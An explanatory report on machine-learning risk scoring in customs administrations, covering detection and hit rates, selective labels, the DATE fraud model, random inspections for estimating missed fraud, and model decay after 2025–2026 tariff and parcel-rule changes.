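# Misuse and Malfunction of AI-Powered Customs Systems: What Can Go Wrong and How to Guard Against It

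## What customs AI does and the ways it can go wrong

Customs administrations are government agencies that collect import duties and stop forbidden or restricted goods, such as narcotics and counterfeits, at the border. Their officers cannot open every box, so they rely on traders' documents, scanners, and some method of choosing which shipments to examine more closely. Officers used to choose based on experience and written rules, such as inspecting a certain product when it comes from a certain port. Machine learning software, which finds patterns in past records instead of following rules that a person wrote, now makes some of these choices. Related software reads X-ray images, suggests tariff codes and compares declared prices with other prices.

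The technology is older than the current interest in AI. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Tax and Customs Administration* (Aslett, González and colleagues, 2024), an International Monetary Fund technical note, dates rule-based "expert systems" in tax and customs to the decades before 2000. It dates the arrival of machine vision in customs to the late 1990s and heavy investment in machine learning to the 2010s.

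### One container, step by step

A container of wooden furniture bound for a seaport, for example, goes through several customs steps. Their order varies between countries, but most administrations have some version of each.

Before the ship carrying the container arrives, the carrier sends a manifest listing the cargo on board and the parties shipping and receiving it. *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation* (Sabatino, 2026), testimony to Congress from a senior official of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), describes how the agency combines such data with intelligence and a program called the Automated Targeting System to pick out high-risk shipments before arrival. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Powered Supply Chain Management* (CBP, 2025) lists AI uses that include searching trade data for unusual patterns and predicting likely smuggling attempts. The furniture might stand out because its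 importer has only ever dealt in fruit. Officers can also select the shipment on a tip, regardless of the software's assessment.

The importer or its broker then files the declaration, which states what the goods are, where they come from and what they cost. It includes an HS code, the Harmonized System number that classifies a product and determines its duty rate. The first six digits are the same worldwide. In South Korea, according to Korea Customs Service's *Transforming Customs Procedures Through Data and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a model recommends codes for an item based on its description, using codes from past declarations and the decisions of a classification committee. Other Korean software compares the stamps and signatures on a certificate of origin with those on file. An officer can reject a suggested code or ask for more documents.

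A model then produces a risk score, which estimates how likely a declaration is to be fraudulent or a shipment to contain contraband. The score helps to decide whether customs releases the furniture straight away, checks its documents or inspects it. Customs officials call this sorting "selectivity". At this stage, a person's power to override the machine depends most on how the administration has arranged the work. Aslett and colleagues distinguish a "human in the loop", who may take part in every final decision, from a "human on the loop", who oversees the system and steps in only on the more critical ones. They single out selectivity as a stage where administrations may be tempted to "automate and forget".

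A container selected for scanning, by its score or by an officer, passes through a large X-ray or gamma-ray machine. At the newer American drive-through scanners, officers in remote command centres look at the images as they come in and mark those that need a second inspection. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, officers may follow up an anomaly with detection dogs or with small devices, such as videoscopes, for places that are hard to reach. Automated image analysis software can do a first reading of the scans, searching for prohibited items or for mismatches with the declaration. CBP wants to use more of it. In a request to industry reported by CDO Magazine, the agency described scan data as outgrowing what people can analyse, and Sabatino told Congress that CBP would use AI to reduce manual image analysis. Officers who read every image can still spot an item that the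 software missed, but they lose that chance if they read only the images it marks.

During a physical inspection, officers look inside the box. What they find overrides every earlier score and goes into the records used to train the next model.

Customs must also determine what the furniture is worth, because duty is usually a percentage of value. Under World Trade Organization rules, the primary basis is the transaction value, the price actually paid or payable. Software can compare the declared price with others; Korea's compares an import's unit price with global prices. A low price is only a reason to ask questions, since real discounts exist, and an officer can accept the importer's invoices and payment records as evidence of the price paid. A dispute arose in Ghana over how much weight a computed value should carry against an invoice.

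Then customs releases the container. Officers can still return to it in an audit months later, and models help to choose the audits too.

WCO's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Customs* (2025), a March project report from the World Customs Organization, the intergovernmental body for customs, describes AI systems as advisory tools. On paper, human officers remain responsible for decisions, but the report leaves open who is liable for those driven by AI. China Customs funded the report, which did not go through the WCO's formal approval process and is not an official WCO position. The same project also published a case study of AI at China Customs, according to WCO's *Smart Customs Project releases a case study on the adoption of AI* (2025), so the project's funder is also one of its subjects. The March report is a guide for administrations that want to adopt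 AI, and the problems it lists are more useful here than the benefits it promises.

Officers have the last word, but in practice they can overrule only the scores that reach them. A container with a high score goes to an officer, who may decide that the score is wrong. A container with a low score may be released without anyone looking at it, unless it is selected because of a tip, a separate rule or a random inspection (an examination of shipments chosen by chance, whatever their risk score).

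### How widely administrations use it

In the spring of 2024, the World Customs Organization surveyed its 186 members, and 116 replied (WCO, 2024). Twelve reported that they had fully deployed AI or machine learning, 43 were developing or piloting it, and 45 were considering it. About one in ten respondents used AI if only full deployment counts, or a little under half if development and pilots also count.

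Older and broader figures look higher. WTO (2022), a joint study with the WCO, reports that over half of respondents to a 2021 survey were already using AI, machine learning and networked sensors. That survey question probably counted pilots and partial uses, since otherwise use would have collapsed in three years. Aslett and colleagues cite an OECD survey in which 44 of 80 tax administrations reported some use of AI, and they suggest that this is roughly the minimum for customs. That fits the WCO's count only if "some use" includes work well short of full deployment.

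The 70 members that did not reply to the 2024 survey may be further behind than those that did, although richer regions were not always more likely to reply. East and Southern Africa had the highest response rate, at 79%, compared with 58% for Europe. The figures are also more than two years old, and adoption has probably grown since. A further survey in 2025 drew replies from 61 members, according to a March notice from WCO (2026). WCO (2026) announced that in June its Council approved an updated *Study Report on Disruptive Technologies*, which incorporates findings from member surveys.

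Korea Customs Service uses AI models at stages from the cargo manifest to the later audit, including risk selection, X-ray reading and price search. CBP listed 83 of the 238 AI uses in the US Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), though that figure covers all of the agency's work, not only cargo.

In the 2024 survey, WCO asked members where they needed help. The most common answer was technical skills, which 97 members named. An administration that lacks the staff to test a model has to accept its supplier's performance figures without checking them.

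### Malfunction, evasion and misuse

Suppose that the furniture container holds hidden drugs and that customs releases it unopened. There are three quite different ways for this to happen.

When a customs AI system wrongly lets a shipment through, the cause may be malfunction, evasion or misuse. A malfunction is a failure that no one intends. For example, a risk model trained mostly on high-value cargo may underrate the risk of a shipment of cheap furniture. In evasion, a trader or smuggler deceives the system, for instance with false documents that make the shipment look routine. In misuse, someone with access or authority abuses the system. An officer may take a bribe to remove a container from the inspection list, or an intruder may remove it using a stolen password. An authority can also misuse a working system by targeting traders it dislikes or by using trade data for a purpose that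 the law does not allow.

In all these cases, the container's record might show a low score, no inspection and a release, but the remedies have little in common. Better training data would fix the malfunction but do nothing about the bribe. Access controls and logs of who changed what would help against the bribe but would not stop a stranger from submitting a false invoice.

A model's measured error rate predicts malfunction better than it predicts evasion or misuse. It is a fair guide to future malfunctions as long as trade continues to resemble the test data. It is a poorer guide to evasion because evaders do not behave like a random sample. Sabatino told Congress that smuggling organizations adjust their concealment tactics to avoid detection, so they have a reason to send more of whatever a system misses. The error rate offers hardly any guidance on misuse, since the model may have scored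 the container correctly before somebody overruled it.

Official guidance tends to cover malfunction more fully than misuse. A table in the 2025 WCO project report lists eight common problems with AI models in customs, all of them unintended, including training data that leave out some kinds of shipment, outdated prejudice against particular countries, and models that still reflect trade before the pandemic. The report covers attacks on algorithms elsewhere, under cybersecurity, and touches on corruption when it says that human validation of AI outputs needs a "robust integrity policy" behind it. That point deserves more prominence, because letting officers override a model's score is the main protection against malfunction but also makes corruption possible.

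A wrong HS code can be accidental or deliberate, and officers often cannot tell which at first. Intent affects the penalty, but it matters for defence mainly because people who misclassify goods on purpose adapt to the controls.

### Hit rate, detection rate and false alarms

Several measures describe how well a system separates bad shipments from good ones, and people confuse them easily.

The *detection rate*, or recall, is the share of all fraudulent or contraband shipments that the system catches. The *hit rate*, or precision, is the share of inspected or flagged shipments in which something wrong turns up. A *false alarm* is a flag on a lawful shipment. The *inspection rate* is the share of shipments that officers physically examine.

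In an invented example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 containers hold contraband. A detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It therefore flags 900 containers that hold contraband and 19,980 that don't, so only about 4% of its flags are correct.

| | Contraband | Lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 19,980 | 20,880 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 979,020 | 979,120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

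The detection rate is 90%. The hit rate is 900 out of 20,880, or about 4%. Officers who opened every flagged container would open some 23 of them for each one that held contraband. Nothing has malfunctioned. Lawful containers outnumber the others by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more flags than the contraband does. In general, if p is the share of containers with contraband, d the detection rate and f the share of lawful containers that the detector flags, then

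hit rate = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

and when p is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. Raising d from 90% to a perfect 100% would lift the hit rate only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Cutting f from 2% to 0.2% would lift it to 31%.

A 4% hit rate can still be useful. Officers who opened 20,880 containers at random would expect to find contraband in about 21 of them, compared with 900 here. Whether the difference justifies 19,980 needless delays depends on what the contraband is and how long each check takes.

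Accuracy, the share of all containers that the system classifies correctly, is a misleading measure here. The detector's accuracy is just under 98%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. The project report nevertheless lists accuracy first among its performance metrics, ahead of precision and recall. A buyer who compared products on accuracy alone could choose one that never flags anything.

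In practice, customs seldom scans every container. Suppose that risk scores select 50,000 of the million containers for scanning, and that these include 500 of the 1,000 with contraband. The same detector now finds 450 of those 500 and raises 990 false alarms, so its hit rate is 31%. The system looks much better than before to the officers at the scanner, but it catches only 45% of all the contraband, because the detection rates of successive steps multiply (50% × 90%). Of the 550 contraband containers it misses, 500 were never scanned.

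False alarms are also easier to notice than misses. When a false alarm occurs, the importer waits, perhaps pays for storage, and complains, while the officer opens the box, finds furniture and records it. A miss is a silent error, meaning a wrong output that sets off no alarm and that nobody checks, and the smuggler does not report it. Customs can therefore calculate its hit rate from its own inspection records, but it cannot calculate its detection rate without knowing how much it missed. It usually knows the truth only about the shipments that someone chose to inspect, a condition called selective labels.

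According to Sabatino, American officers scanned more than 17 million sea containers, rail cars and vehicles in the 2025 fiscal year, and the scans led them to 110,000 pounds of narcotics and 66 undeclared passengers. Sabatino presented this as clear evidence of effectiveness, but it shows only that the scanners find some of what is hidden. Without an estimate of what they missed, the detection rate could be 90% or 10%.

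This imbalance can distort how an administration tunes its system. Most detectors produce a score, and someone sets the threshold above which the score becomes a flag. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. Traders delayed by false alarms will press for a higher threshold, and hardly anyone is in a position to complain about the misses. The project report lists a reduced need for random inspections as a benefit of accurate models. But random inspections are one of the few ways to find out what the model has missed, even though they look wasteful by their hit rate, which would be one in a thousand in the example.

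## Risk scores for import declarations and the fraud they miss

A risk model scores an import using the declaration rather than the goods themselves. Its information about fraud comes from what officers recorded after earlier inspections, so the scores can miss kinds of fraud that those records leave out.

### From past inspections to a ranked list

The simplest models involve little more than counting. *Inspecting less to inspect better* (Geourjon, Laporte and colleagues, 2012) describes one that Senegal's customs administration was developing. It calculates the share of each importer's past declarations that turned out to be fraudulent. It does the same for the HS code, the country of origin and the customs regime (the legal procedure under which the goods enter), and then takes a weighted average of the four rates. If a furniture importer's rate were 0.5% and the other three were 2%, 1%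 and 0.7%, an equally weighted average would be 1.05%. The system's threshold is 1%, so the furniture would go to an officer.

Machine learning replaces the average with a formula fitted to data. The training data are a table with a row for each inspected declaration. Most columns hold inputs, such as the importer, the declarant (often a broker), the HS code, the origin, the price and the weight, and one column holds the inspection result. Training adjusts the formula until fraudulent rows tend to get higher scores than honest ones. The model then scores each new declaration, and officers work down from the top of the list until their time runs out. A declaration's rank therefore matters more than its score, and one with a 30% chance of fraud may go through uninspected on a day when enough others score higher.

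The most useful inputs vary between studies. *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* (2025) found that price deviations and unit values were the strongest signals, and recommended that customs give prices much more weight than volumes. In early tests on Nigerian declarations, *DATE* (Kim, Tsai and colleagues, 2020) found that HS codes and importers' past offences mattered most. The choice affects traders, because a score based on past offences rather than prices reflects the importer's history instead of the shipment.

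### DATE, a model that predicts fraud and revenue

Customs administrations keep most of their targeting models secret, so DATE is useful as an example mainly because its design and test results are public. Researchers in South Korea and Taiwan built it with the WCO and the Nigeria Customs Service, and it is now six years old. The name stands for Dual-task Attentive Tree-aware Embedding. The model works in three steps:

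1. A set of 100 decision trees sorts the declaration. Each tree applies up to four yes-or-no tests, such as whether the goods weigh more than 100 kg and whether there are more than five items. The declaration ends up at one endpoint in each tree, and each endpoint amounts to a short rule that the declaration satisfies.
2. A neural network turns each of those rules into a list of 16 numbers, and does the same for the importer and the HS code. It then weights the rules by their relevance to this importer and this product. WCO (2020) compares this step to the head of a targeting centre who has reports from 100 analysts and pays more attention to those who know the importer or the goods.
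3. The network combines all this into two predictions, the probability of fraud and the extra revenue that an inspection would recover.

Training minimises a single combined error:

L = L_cls + α L_rev + λ‖Θ‖²

Here L_cls measures errors in predicting fraud, L_rev measures errors in predicting revenue, and α sets how much the revenue errors count. The last term penalises large parameter values, which makes the model less likely to fit quirks of the training data. Customs can rank declarations by either prediction.

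The researchers trained DATE on declarations from 2013 to 2016 and tested it on 276,440 from 2017, of which 2.24% were fraudulent. Ranking by predicted fraud gave these results:

| Inspection rate | Hit rate | Detection rate | Share of recoverable revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.7% | 41.3% | 45.0% |
| 2% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 67.1% |
| 5% | 38.8% | 86.5% | 84.4% |
| 10% | 20.2% | 90.3% | 89.0% |

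At a 1% inspection rate, the model is almost always right and still misses most of the fraud. The cause is the budget, as this identity shows:

detection rate = hit rate × inspection rate / fraud rate

With 2.24% of declarations fraudulent, inspecting 1% of all declarations could catch at most 45% of the fraud, even with a perfect ranking. As officers work further down the list, the hit rate falls and the detection rate rises. A manager who rewarded officers for their hit rate would therefore give them a reason to stop early.

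XGBoost, a standard tree-based model, already reached a hit rate of 90.0% at the same 1% inspection rate, so much of DATE's accuracy was not new. But the declarations XGBoost picked accounted for only 24.6% of the recoverable revenue, so DATE's main gain was in finding the frauds that cost the most revenue.

The researchers could calculate a detection rate only because Nigeria inspected nearly every import, but their data had a flaw. When Nigerian officers find that an importer has undervalued goods, they correct the values. Because of a technical glitch, the researchers received these corrected values for fraudulent declarations instead of the original ones. The model may therefore have learned partly to recognise corrections, which no new declaration would contain. To check, Kim and colleagues reduced the values of fraudulent declarations by 40% and ran the test again. At a 5% inspection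 rate, the share of revenue fell from 84.0% to 77.7%, and the hit rate barely changed. This result is somewhat reassuring, but a uniform cut cannot reproduce what each importer actually declared.

"Fraud" in these figures means undervaluation, wrong HS codes and false origins. It excludes smuggling of undeclared goods, so the results can't be used to judge how well such a model would find drugs hidden in correctly described furniture.

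### Scarce labels and newer models

Few customs administrations inspect every declaration. One that inspects 2% has results, or labels, for only 2% of the declarations it could use to train a model. GraphFC, a graph neural network from 2023, addresses this shortage by linking related declarations, so that information from inspected ones can improve the scores of uninspected ones. On data from three countries, its reported detection rate was up to 252% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best earlier model. An improvement that large is possible only when the earlier rate was low, since no detection rate can exceed 100%. The model can also learn from uninspected declarations only which shipments resemble each other, so if officers have never found a case of a new scheme, it has no labeled example to link other shipments to.

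Customs administrations with few records could also borrow from countries with more data. IBS Data Science Group's *BACUDA*, a summary of the research that followed DATE, describes a proposed platform that would let them build a model using knowledge from other administrations.

The newer customs models are mostly simpler than DATE. WCO's *An analytic model for fraud detection and advanced online course* (2022) announced LITE DATE, a lighter version with source code and training material. *Higher Precision, Faster Deployment* (2025) presents a successor with a detection rate of 79.0% and a hit rate of 22.0%, against 79.9% and 20.8% for LITE DATE. The gain is small and the test was easy. The data were synthetic, and a random split let the model train on declarations later than some of those it was tested on, which would be impossible in real use. The code also set the flagging threshold on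 the same data it used to measure the results. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the model is ready for operational use.

Other recent work uses no inspection results. Bin Ramli (2025), in *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data*, searched 100,000 trade records for unusual prices, very large trades and vague descriptions, and marked 1,288 shipments as high priority for review. This kind of method can pick out a scheme that officers have never caught. However, unusual shipments are often lawful, and without inspections nobody knows how many of the 1,288 were fraudulent. The Nigerian test gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost without inspection results. A model that looked only for outliers had a hit rate of 5.6% at a 1% inspection rate, compared with about 90% for models trained on inspection results.

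Research on financial fraud has taken a similar approach to GraphFC. *Graph-Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control* (2026) combines a graph network with training that needs no labels, but its results don't apply directly to customs because bank fraud records differ too much from customs inspections.

### How a model shapes its own training data

Scarce labels would be a smaller problem if officers inspected a representative sample. In practice, the model helps to choose the sample, which creates a loop:

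1. A model trained on past inspections ranks the new declarations.
2. Officers inspect those with the highest scores and record what they find.
3. Customs releases the rest, and nobody learns whether they were fraudulent.
4. The next model trains on the new inspection results. It can draw finer distinctions among the sorts of shipment that already looked suspicious, but it has no new evidence about the others.
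5. The new model ranks the next declarations, and the loop starts again.

Suppose that several furniture importers with clean records begin to understate their prices. Their risk scores are low, so officers do not inspect them and find no fraud. A year later their records are still clean, and nothing in the data would lead the next model to score them higher. If developers label uninspected declarations as honest to get more training data, the model will also treat the undetected frauds as evidence that such importers are safe.

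Selective labels cause similar problems in other fields. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart-disease prediction, links them to "verification bias" in medicine, where doctors give the definitive test only to some patients and then misjudge how accurate the first test was. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve.

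Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, simulated the loop with real declarations from three African countries that had inspected nearly everything. They hid the results of inspections that would not have happened at a lower rate. They began with a month of full results, cut the inspection rate in steps to 10%, and retrained DATE every week on the declarations it had selected.

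In country T, the model that always chose the highest-scoring declarations ended up recovering 15.6% of the revenue that a perfect ranking would have recovered from the same number of inspections. When the simulation chose a tenth of the inspections at random, the figure was 56.7%. In the other two countries, the random tenth made a difference of less than two percentage points (59.6% against 61.5%, and 83.2% against 84.0%). The loop therefore doesn't always do serious damage, but it did in the country where the researchers also found large shifts in where goods came from. The hit rate in country T was also poor, which would have warned managers, but they could have mistaken it for a sign that traders had become more honest.

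Statistics can correct for some of the bias. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which auditors check every case with a score above 0.5 and only a few of the rest. If each case's true outcome equals its score, and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true average is 0.5, but the average among the audited cases is close to 0.75. Auditors can correct this by giving more weight to audited cases that were unlikely to be chosen, but weighting doesn't help if low-scoring cases had no chance of an audit.

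Officers also act on information missing from the data, such as a driver who seems nervous. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when decisions depend on such information, researchers can generally estimate only a range for a model's performance unless they make further assumptions.

### Flagged because of earlier flags

The same loop can work against an importer. Suppose two importers each file 1,000 declarations a year, 50 of them fraudulent. Officers inspect 500 of the first importer's declarations and find 25 frauds. They inspect 40 of the second importer's and find two. If the model divides the frauds found by all declarations, it calculates a fraud rate of 2.5% for the first importer and 0.2% for the second. The first looks more than 12 times as risky, although both commit fraud at the same rate, so officers will inspect it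 even more the next year.

Senegal's system and DATE both calculate an importer's record in this way. This did no harm in their tests because both countries were checking almost every declaration in some form. But both projects aimed to reduce inspections, and the bias appears when fewer declarations are inspected. Dividing by inspected declarations instead gives 5% for both importers, though the second importer's rate would be based on only 40 inspections.

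An honest importer with a bad score should escape it in time, since each clean inspection improves its record. That depends on officers recording the clean results, on old offences losing weight, and on how customs uses the "high risk" category. According to Geourjon and colleagues, very high-risk operators go to physical inspection almost every time, compared with about 20% of ordinary operators, because the category is itself a reason to inspect.

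The Nigerian results suggest that an importer's history deserves less weight. Ranking declarations only by the importer's past fraud rate gave a hit rate of 11.4% at a 1% inspection rate, far below DATE's 92.7%. At a 5% inspection rate, DATE caught 90% of the fraud by importers it had no data on, compared with 74% of the fraud by importers with more than 250 past declarations. However, when the researchers left the importer and the HS code out of the neural network, the hit rate at 1% inspection fell by only three points, but the share of revenue dropped from 45% to 28%.

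### Measuring missed fraud with random inspections

Customs agencies can test a new model by checking whether it would have selected the frauds that officers already know about, but this leaves out any fraud the old inspections missed. Senegal ran this test for the first half of 2011. In the first quarter, the new system would have sent about 2,000 declarations to close inspection instead of 5,200, and would still have included 28 of the 34 known frauds. In the second quarter, it would have included 24 of 45. Geourjon and colleagues called that only slightly worse, but the share of known frauds included fell from 82% to 53%.

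Random inspections of the declarations that risk scores did not flag give an estimate of the fraud the scores miss. For example, officers might inspect the 5,000 highest-scoring declarations out of 100,000 and find fraud in 2,000. That 40% hit rate is far higher than in the West African countries where fewer than 3% of inspections found anything. The officers then inspect 1,000 declarations drawn at random from the remaining 95,000 and find fraud in 20.

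Each of the 1,000 stands for 95 declarations, so the 20 frauds found among them imply about 20 × 95 = 1,900 frauds among the declarations that the model passed over. Adding the 2,000 it caught gives an estimated total of 3,900, so its detection rate is 2,000 / 3,900, or about 51%. The 40% hit rate alone could not have shown that the model missed nearly half of the frauds.

A different random sample of 1,000 declarations might have contained 14 frauds or 27. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,240 to 2,920 missed frauds, which corresponds to a detection rate between 41% and 62%. Even at 62%, the model misses more than a third of the fraud.

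Some shipments may be fraudulent even if random inspections find no fraud. If a share p of shipments is fraudulent, the chance that n random inspections are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n clean inspections, the fraud rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 1,000 clean inspections that is 0.3%, or about 285 frauds among the 95,000 shipments.

Customs administrations that audit only the declarations a model flags never find out how much fraud it misses. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on errors in AI-labelled data, describes checking only flagged records as common practice and warns that this overlooks the missed cases.

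### What random inspections cost and what they overlook

Random inspections take officers' time away from suspicious shipments. In the example, 1,000 random inspections found 20 frauds, while the next 1,000 declarations on the ranked list might have yielded 100. The lawful traders among the other 980 also had to wait. An administration can save time by checking documents for most of the sample and opening only some of the boxes, although a document check will not reveal hidden goods. It can also draw more of the sample from middling scores, where it expects more fraud, as long as every declaration keeps a known chance of selection. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) tests audit methods from other fields that try to save effort in a similar way. It uses purely random auditing as a baseline because that method's guarantee on the error rate holds by design.

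For rare contraband, an administration would need more random inspections than it could carry out. The table shows how the number needed depends on how common the problem is among the shipments the model lets through.

| Share of shipments affected | Inspections for a 95% chance of at least one find | Inspections to estimate the share to within about a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 96,000 |
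| 0.001% | 300,000 | 9.6 million |

Random inspection can measure common fraud such as undervaluation much better than it can measure rare crimes such as weapons smuggling. For the rarest and most dangerous goods, customs has to rely on other evidence, such as intelligence, seizures further inland and tests with planted items.

Inspections also miss some fraud. If officers notice only 80% of the fraud in the shipments they inspect, the random sample contained 25 frauds, not just the 20 they found, and the estimate of missed fraud rises from 1,900 to 2,375. Officers will also have overlooked 500 frauds among the 5,000 shipments with the top scores. Together, these corrections lower the detection rate from 51% to 41%. The error may be larger in the random sample, because an officer who knows that a shipment has a low score has less reason to search it carefully. Customs can hide the score and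 the reason for selection from the officer, and can have a second officer repeat some of the inspections. A corrupt officer who falsely reports finding nothing distorts the estimate in the same way, and the false report also enters the training data.

*Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?*, a study of Madagascar's customs, found that giving inspectors third-party valuation advice on particular high-risk declarations increased the fraud they found. Without that advice, inspectors presumably labeled some fraudulent declarations "honest."

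Trade statistics offer a partial check that does not depend on inspectors. Customs can compare its import records with the exporting countries' records, a method called mirror analysis. If the exporting country recorded far more furniture than the importing country did, traders may be undervaluing the furniture or declaring it as something else, though shipping costs and delays also cause differences. *Predicting Customs Fraud Using Machine Learning and Mirror Analysis in Togo* found that combining mirror analysis with machine learning improved fraud detection. Mirror analysis usually identifies a suspicious product or trade route rather than a particular declaration, because customs can rarely match individual shipments across two countries.

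Traders also respond to inspections. Geourjon and colleagues observed that customs seldom updated the fixed selection rules common in developing countries, which gave fraudsters time to change their behaviour and avoid detection. A model that nobody retrains has the same weakness. Senegal's system therefore selects some declarations purely at random and sends an importer to inspection if officers have not inspected it in the past three months. This prevents traders, and officials who know the criteria and want to help them, from relying on a low score to avoid inspection. But old measurements become outdated as fraud changes in response to the rules, so an administration has to keep drawing new random samples.

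## Changing trade patterns and the decay of risk models

A risk model can become less accurate even if no one modifies it, because it keeps applying patterns from past inspections while importers, products, prices and methods of fraud change. Such a change, whether in the data or in the link between the data and fraud, is called concept drift.

### Changes in trade and changes in fraud

Let X stand for the contents of a declaration, such as the importer, HS code, origin and price. Let Y be 1 if the declaration is fraudulent and 0 if it is honest. The declarations filed in any week then have a joint distribution with two factors:

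P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) describes how common each kind of declaration is in trade, and P(Y | X) describes how likely a declaration with given contents is to be fraudulent. Drift has occurred if the joint distribution P(X, Y) differs between two dates. A risk score estimates P(Y | X), so a change in P(Y | X) makes the scores wrong. A change in P(X) alone does not make a correct score wrong, but it can bring in kinds of shipment that the training data hardly covered.

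Suppose that established importers file 90% of declarations, 1% of them fraudulent, and new importers file the other 10%, of which 10% are fraudulent. The overall fraud rate is 1.9%. If new importers' share of declarations grows to 30%, the overall rate rises to 3.7%, but the model's estimates for both groups are still right. If the shares stay the same and established importers start cheating three times as often, the overall rate also rises to 3.7%, but the model now underestimates fraud by established importers, who file 90% of declarations.

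The meaning of "concept drift" varies between fields. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a paper on detecting cyberattacks, uses the term only for changes in the behaviours themselves and calls a change in their frequency "data drift". Kim and colleagues, who simulated customs inspection (final version 2022), use "concept drift" for both, as this section does. In their example from country T, two countries supplied most imports of one type of clothing in 2015, but a third had become the main source by 2017.

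Drift also varies in speed. The survey *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) distinguishes sudden drift, such as new fraud tactics after a policy change, from slower drift and from recurring drift, such as fraud that peaks every shopping season.

### New tariffs and parcel rules in 2025 and 2026

Recent trade policy changes are a good example of sudden drift. Until August 2025, most goods worth $800 or less could enter the United States duty-free under the "de minimis" exemption. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption* (2026), the agency processed 1.36 billion such shipments in the 2024 fiscal year, compared with 139 million in 2015. Many entered on manifest data, which often didn't adequately identify the recipient or even the contents.

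An executive order suspended the exemption starting August 29, 2025. U.S. Customs and Border Protection told traders that from that day its system would reject the two kinds of electronic filing previously used for low-value shipments. Importers outside the postal network now have to file ordinary entries, which contain more data. A rule of June 24, 2026 added the suspension to the agency's regulations, and a statute ends the exemption permanently on July 1, 2027.

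Older parcel records are now of limited use for training risk models because they lack many of the fields that new entries contain. Some of the importers filing the new entries have no inspection history. The reasons for cheating changed too. A declared value of $790 used to be suspicious because it was just low enough to avoid duty. After the exemption ended, $790 was no more suspicious than $810, but understating the price of a $200 item began to save money.

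Mondaq's *Customs Fraud Enforcement Is Entering A New Phase* puts average US tariff rates at 7–11%, up from a historical 2–3%, which increases the gain from declaring a false value, code or origin. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held that an emergency-powers law did not authorise the president to impose tariffs, and an order the same day ended the duties based on that law. The government has since used other laws to impose tariffs. A model trained on declarations from late 2025 would therefore reflect some duties that no longer existed by March 2026.

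On July 1, 2026, the European Union ended the duty exemption for consignments worth up to €150 and set a temporary duty of €3 per item until July 2028, under a regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The European Commission's *Ensuring fairness and safety* (2026) explains that "item" here means a tariff classification. For example, five T-shirts cost €3 in duty, and three T-shirts and a watch cost €6. Duty on these parcels now depends on the codes that the seller declares, so wrong or missing codes matter more than when the parcels were exempt.

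A change in trade can be hard to tell from a change in fraud when exporters declare false origins. When tariffs differ between countries, an exporter can gain by sending goods through a low-tariff country and declaring them as made there. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) collects estimates of this trade that range from about $40 billion to $303 billion a year, depending on the method and definition, and accepts that some of the shift in sourcing is legitimate. If one Chinese furniture maker moves production to Vietnam and another only relabels its furniture there, their declarations may look the same. Business Standard's *Trump admin deploys AI to crack down on China-linked tariff dodging* describes a planned AI system that would compare shipments with routing histories and factories' production capacity. These data might show which company has really moved production.

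Neither the US nor the EU appears to have published figures on how accurate its risk models were before and after these changes. The White House reports that American officials found discrepancies after release in 323,677 shipments in the 526 days following the January 2025 inauguration, up from 93,744 in the 526 days before it. More fraud, more checking, or honest confusion about new rules could explain the rise. Sabatino predicts in HSToday's *CBP Modernizes Low-Value Shipment Processing* that the additional data will make targeting more precise, which is plausible but not yet measured. The best measurements of drift in customs models come from older African records.

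### Reserving some inspections for unfamiliar shipments

Kim and colleagues studied the problem because of a live pilot of DATE, the fraud model described in the previous section. In the pilot, they found that concept drift "could be fatal to the model performance". They give no figures from the pilot, so the evidence for that statement is their simulation.

Their remedy builds on the random 10% of inspections that made such a difference in country T. 90% of inspections go to the declarations with DATE's highest fraud scores (exploitation). For the other 10%, officers inspect random or uncertain declarations to learn from them (exploration).

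The researchers compared random exploration with more elaborate methods. One of these, bATE, looks for declarations that would change the model most if officers inspected them, and spreads its choices out so that they don't all resemble each other. It gives each declaration a weight based on its fraud score ŷ:

uncertainty = 1 − 1.8 × |ŷ − 0.5|

The weight is 1 for a score of 0.5, where the model is most uncertain, and 0.1 for a score of 0 or 1. The method then multiplies this weight by the logarithm of the predicted revenue. A variant called gATE switches to random selection when DATE has recently performed badly, since importers may have worked out how the model behaves.

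When the researchers used only exploration in country T, bATE recovered 49.5% of the revenue that a perfect ranking would have recovered, compared with 11.1% for random selection. In the 90/10 mix, bATE's lead over random selection was less than one percentage point. An administration that uses the mix therefore loses little by exploring at random, and random inspections also give it a simple estimate of missed fraud.

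The benefit came mostly from better selections by DATE after it was trained on the exploratory results. Without exploration, all 410,949 inspections in country T fell on 1,392 importers. In the mixed strategy, the exploratory tenth of inspections covered 8,744 importers, and DATE's own selections covered 7,944. Officers found fraud in 36.4% of the declarations that DATE selected only when trained with the exploratory results, compared with 5.9% of those it selected only when trained without them. The latter rate was below the country's average of 8.2%.

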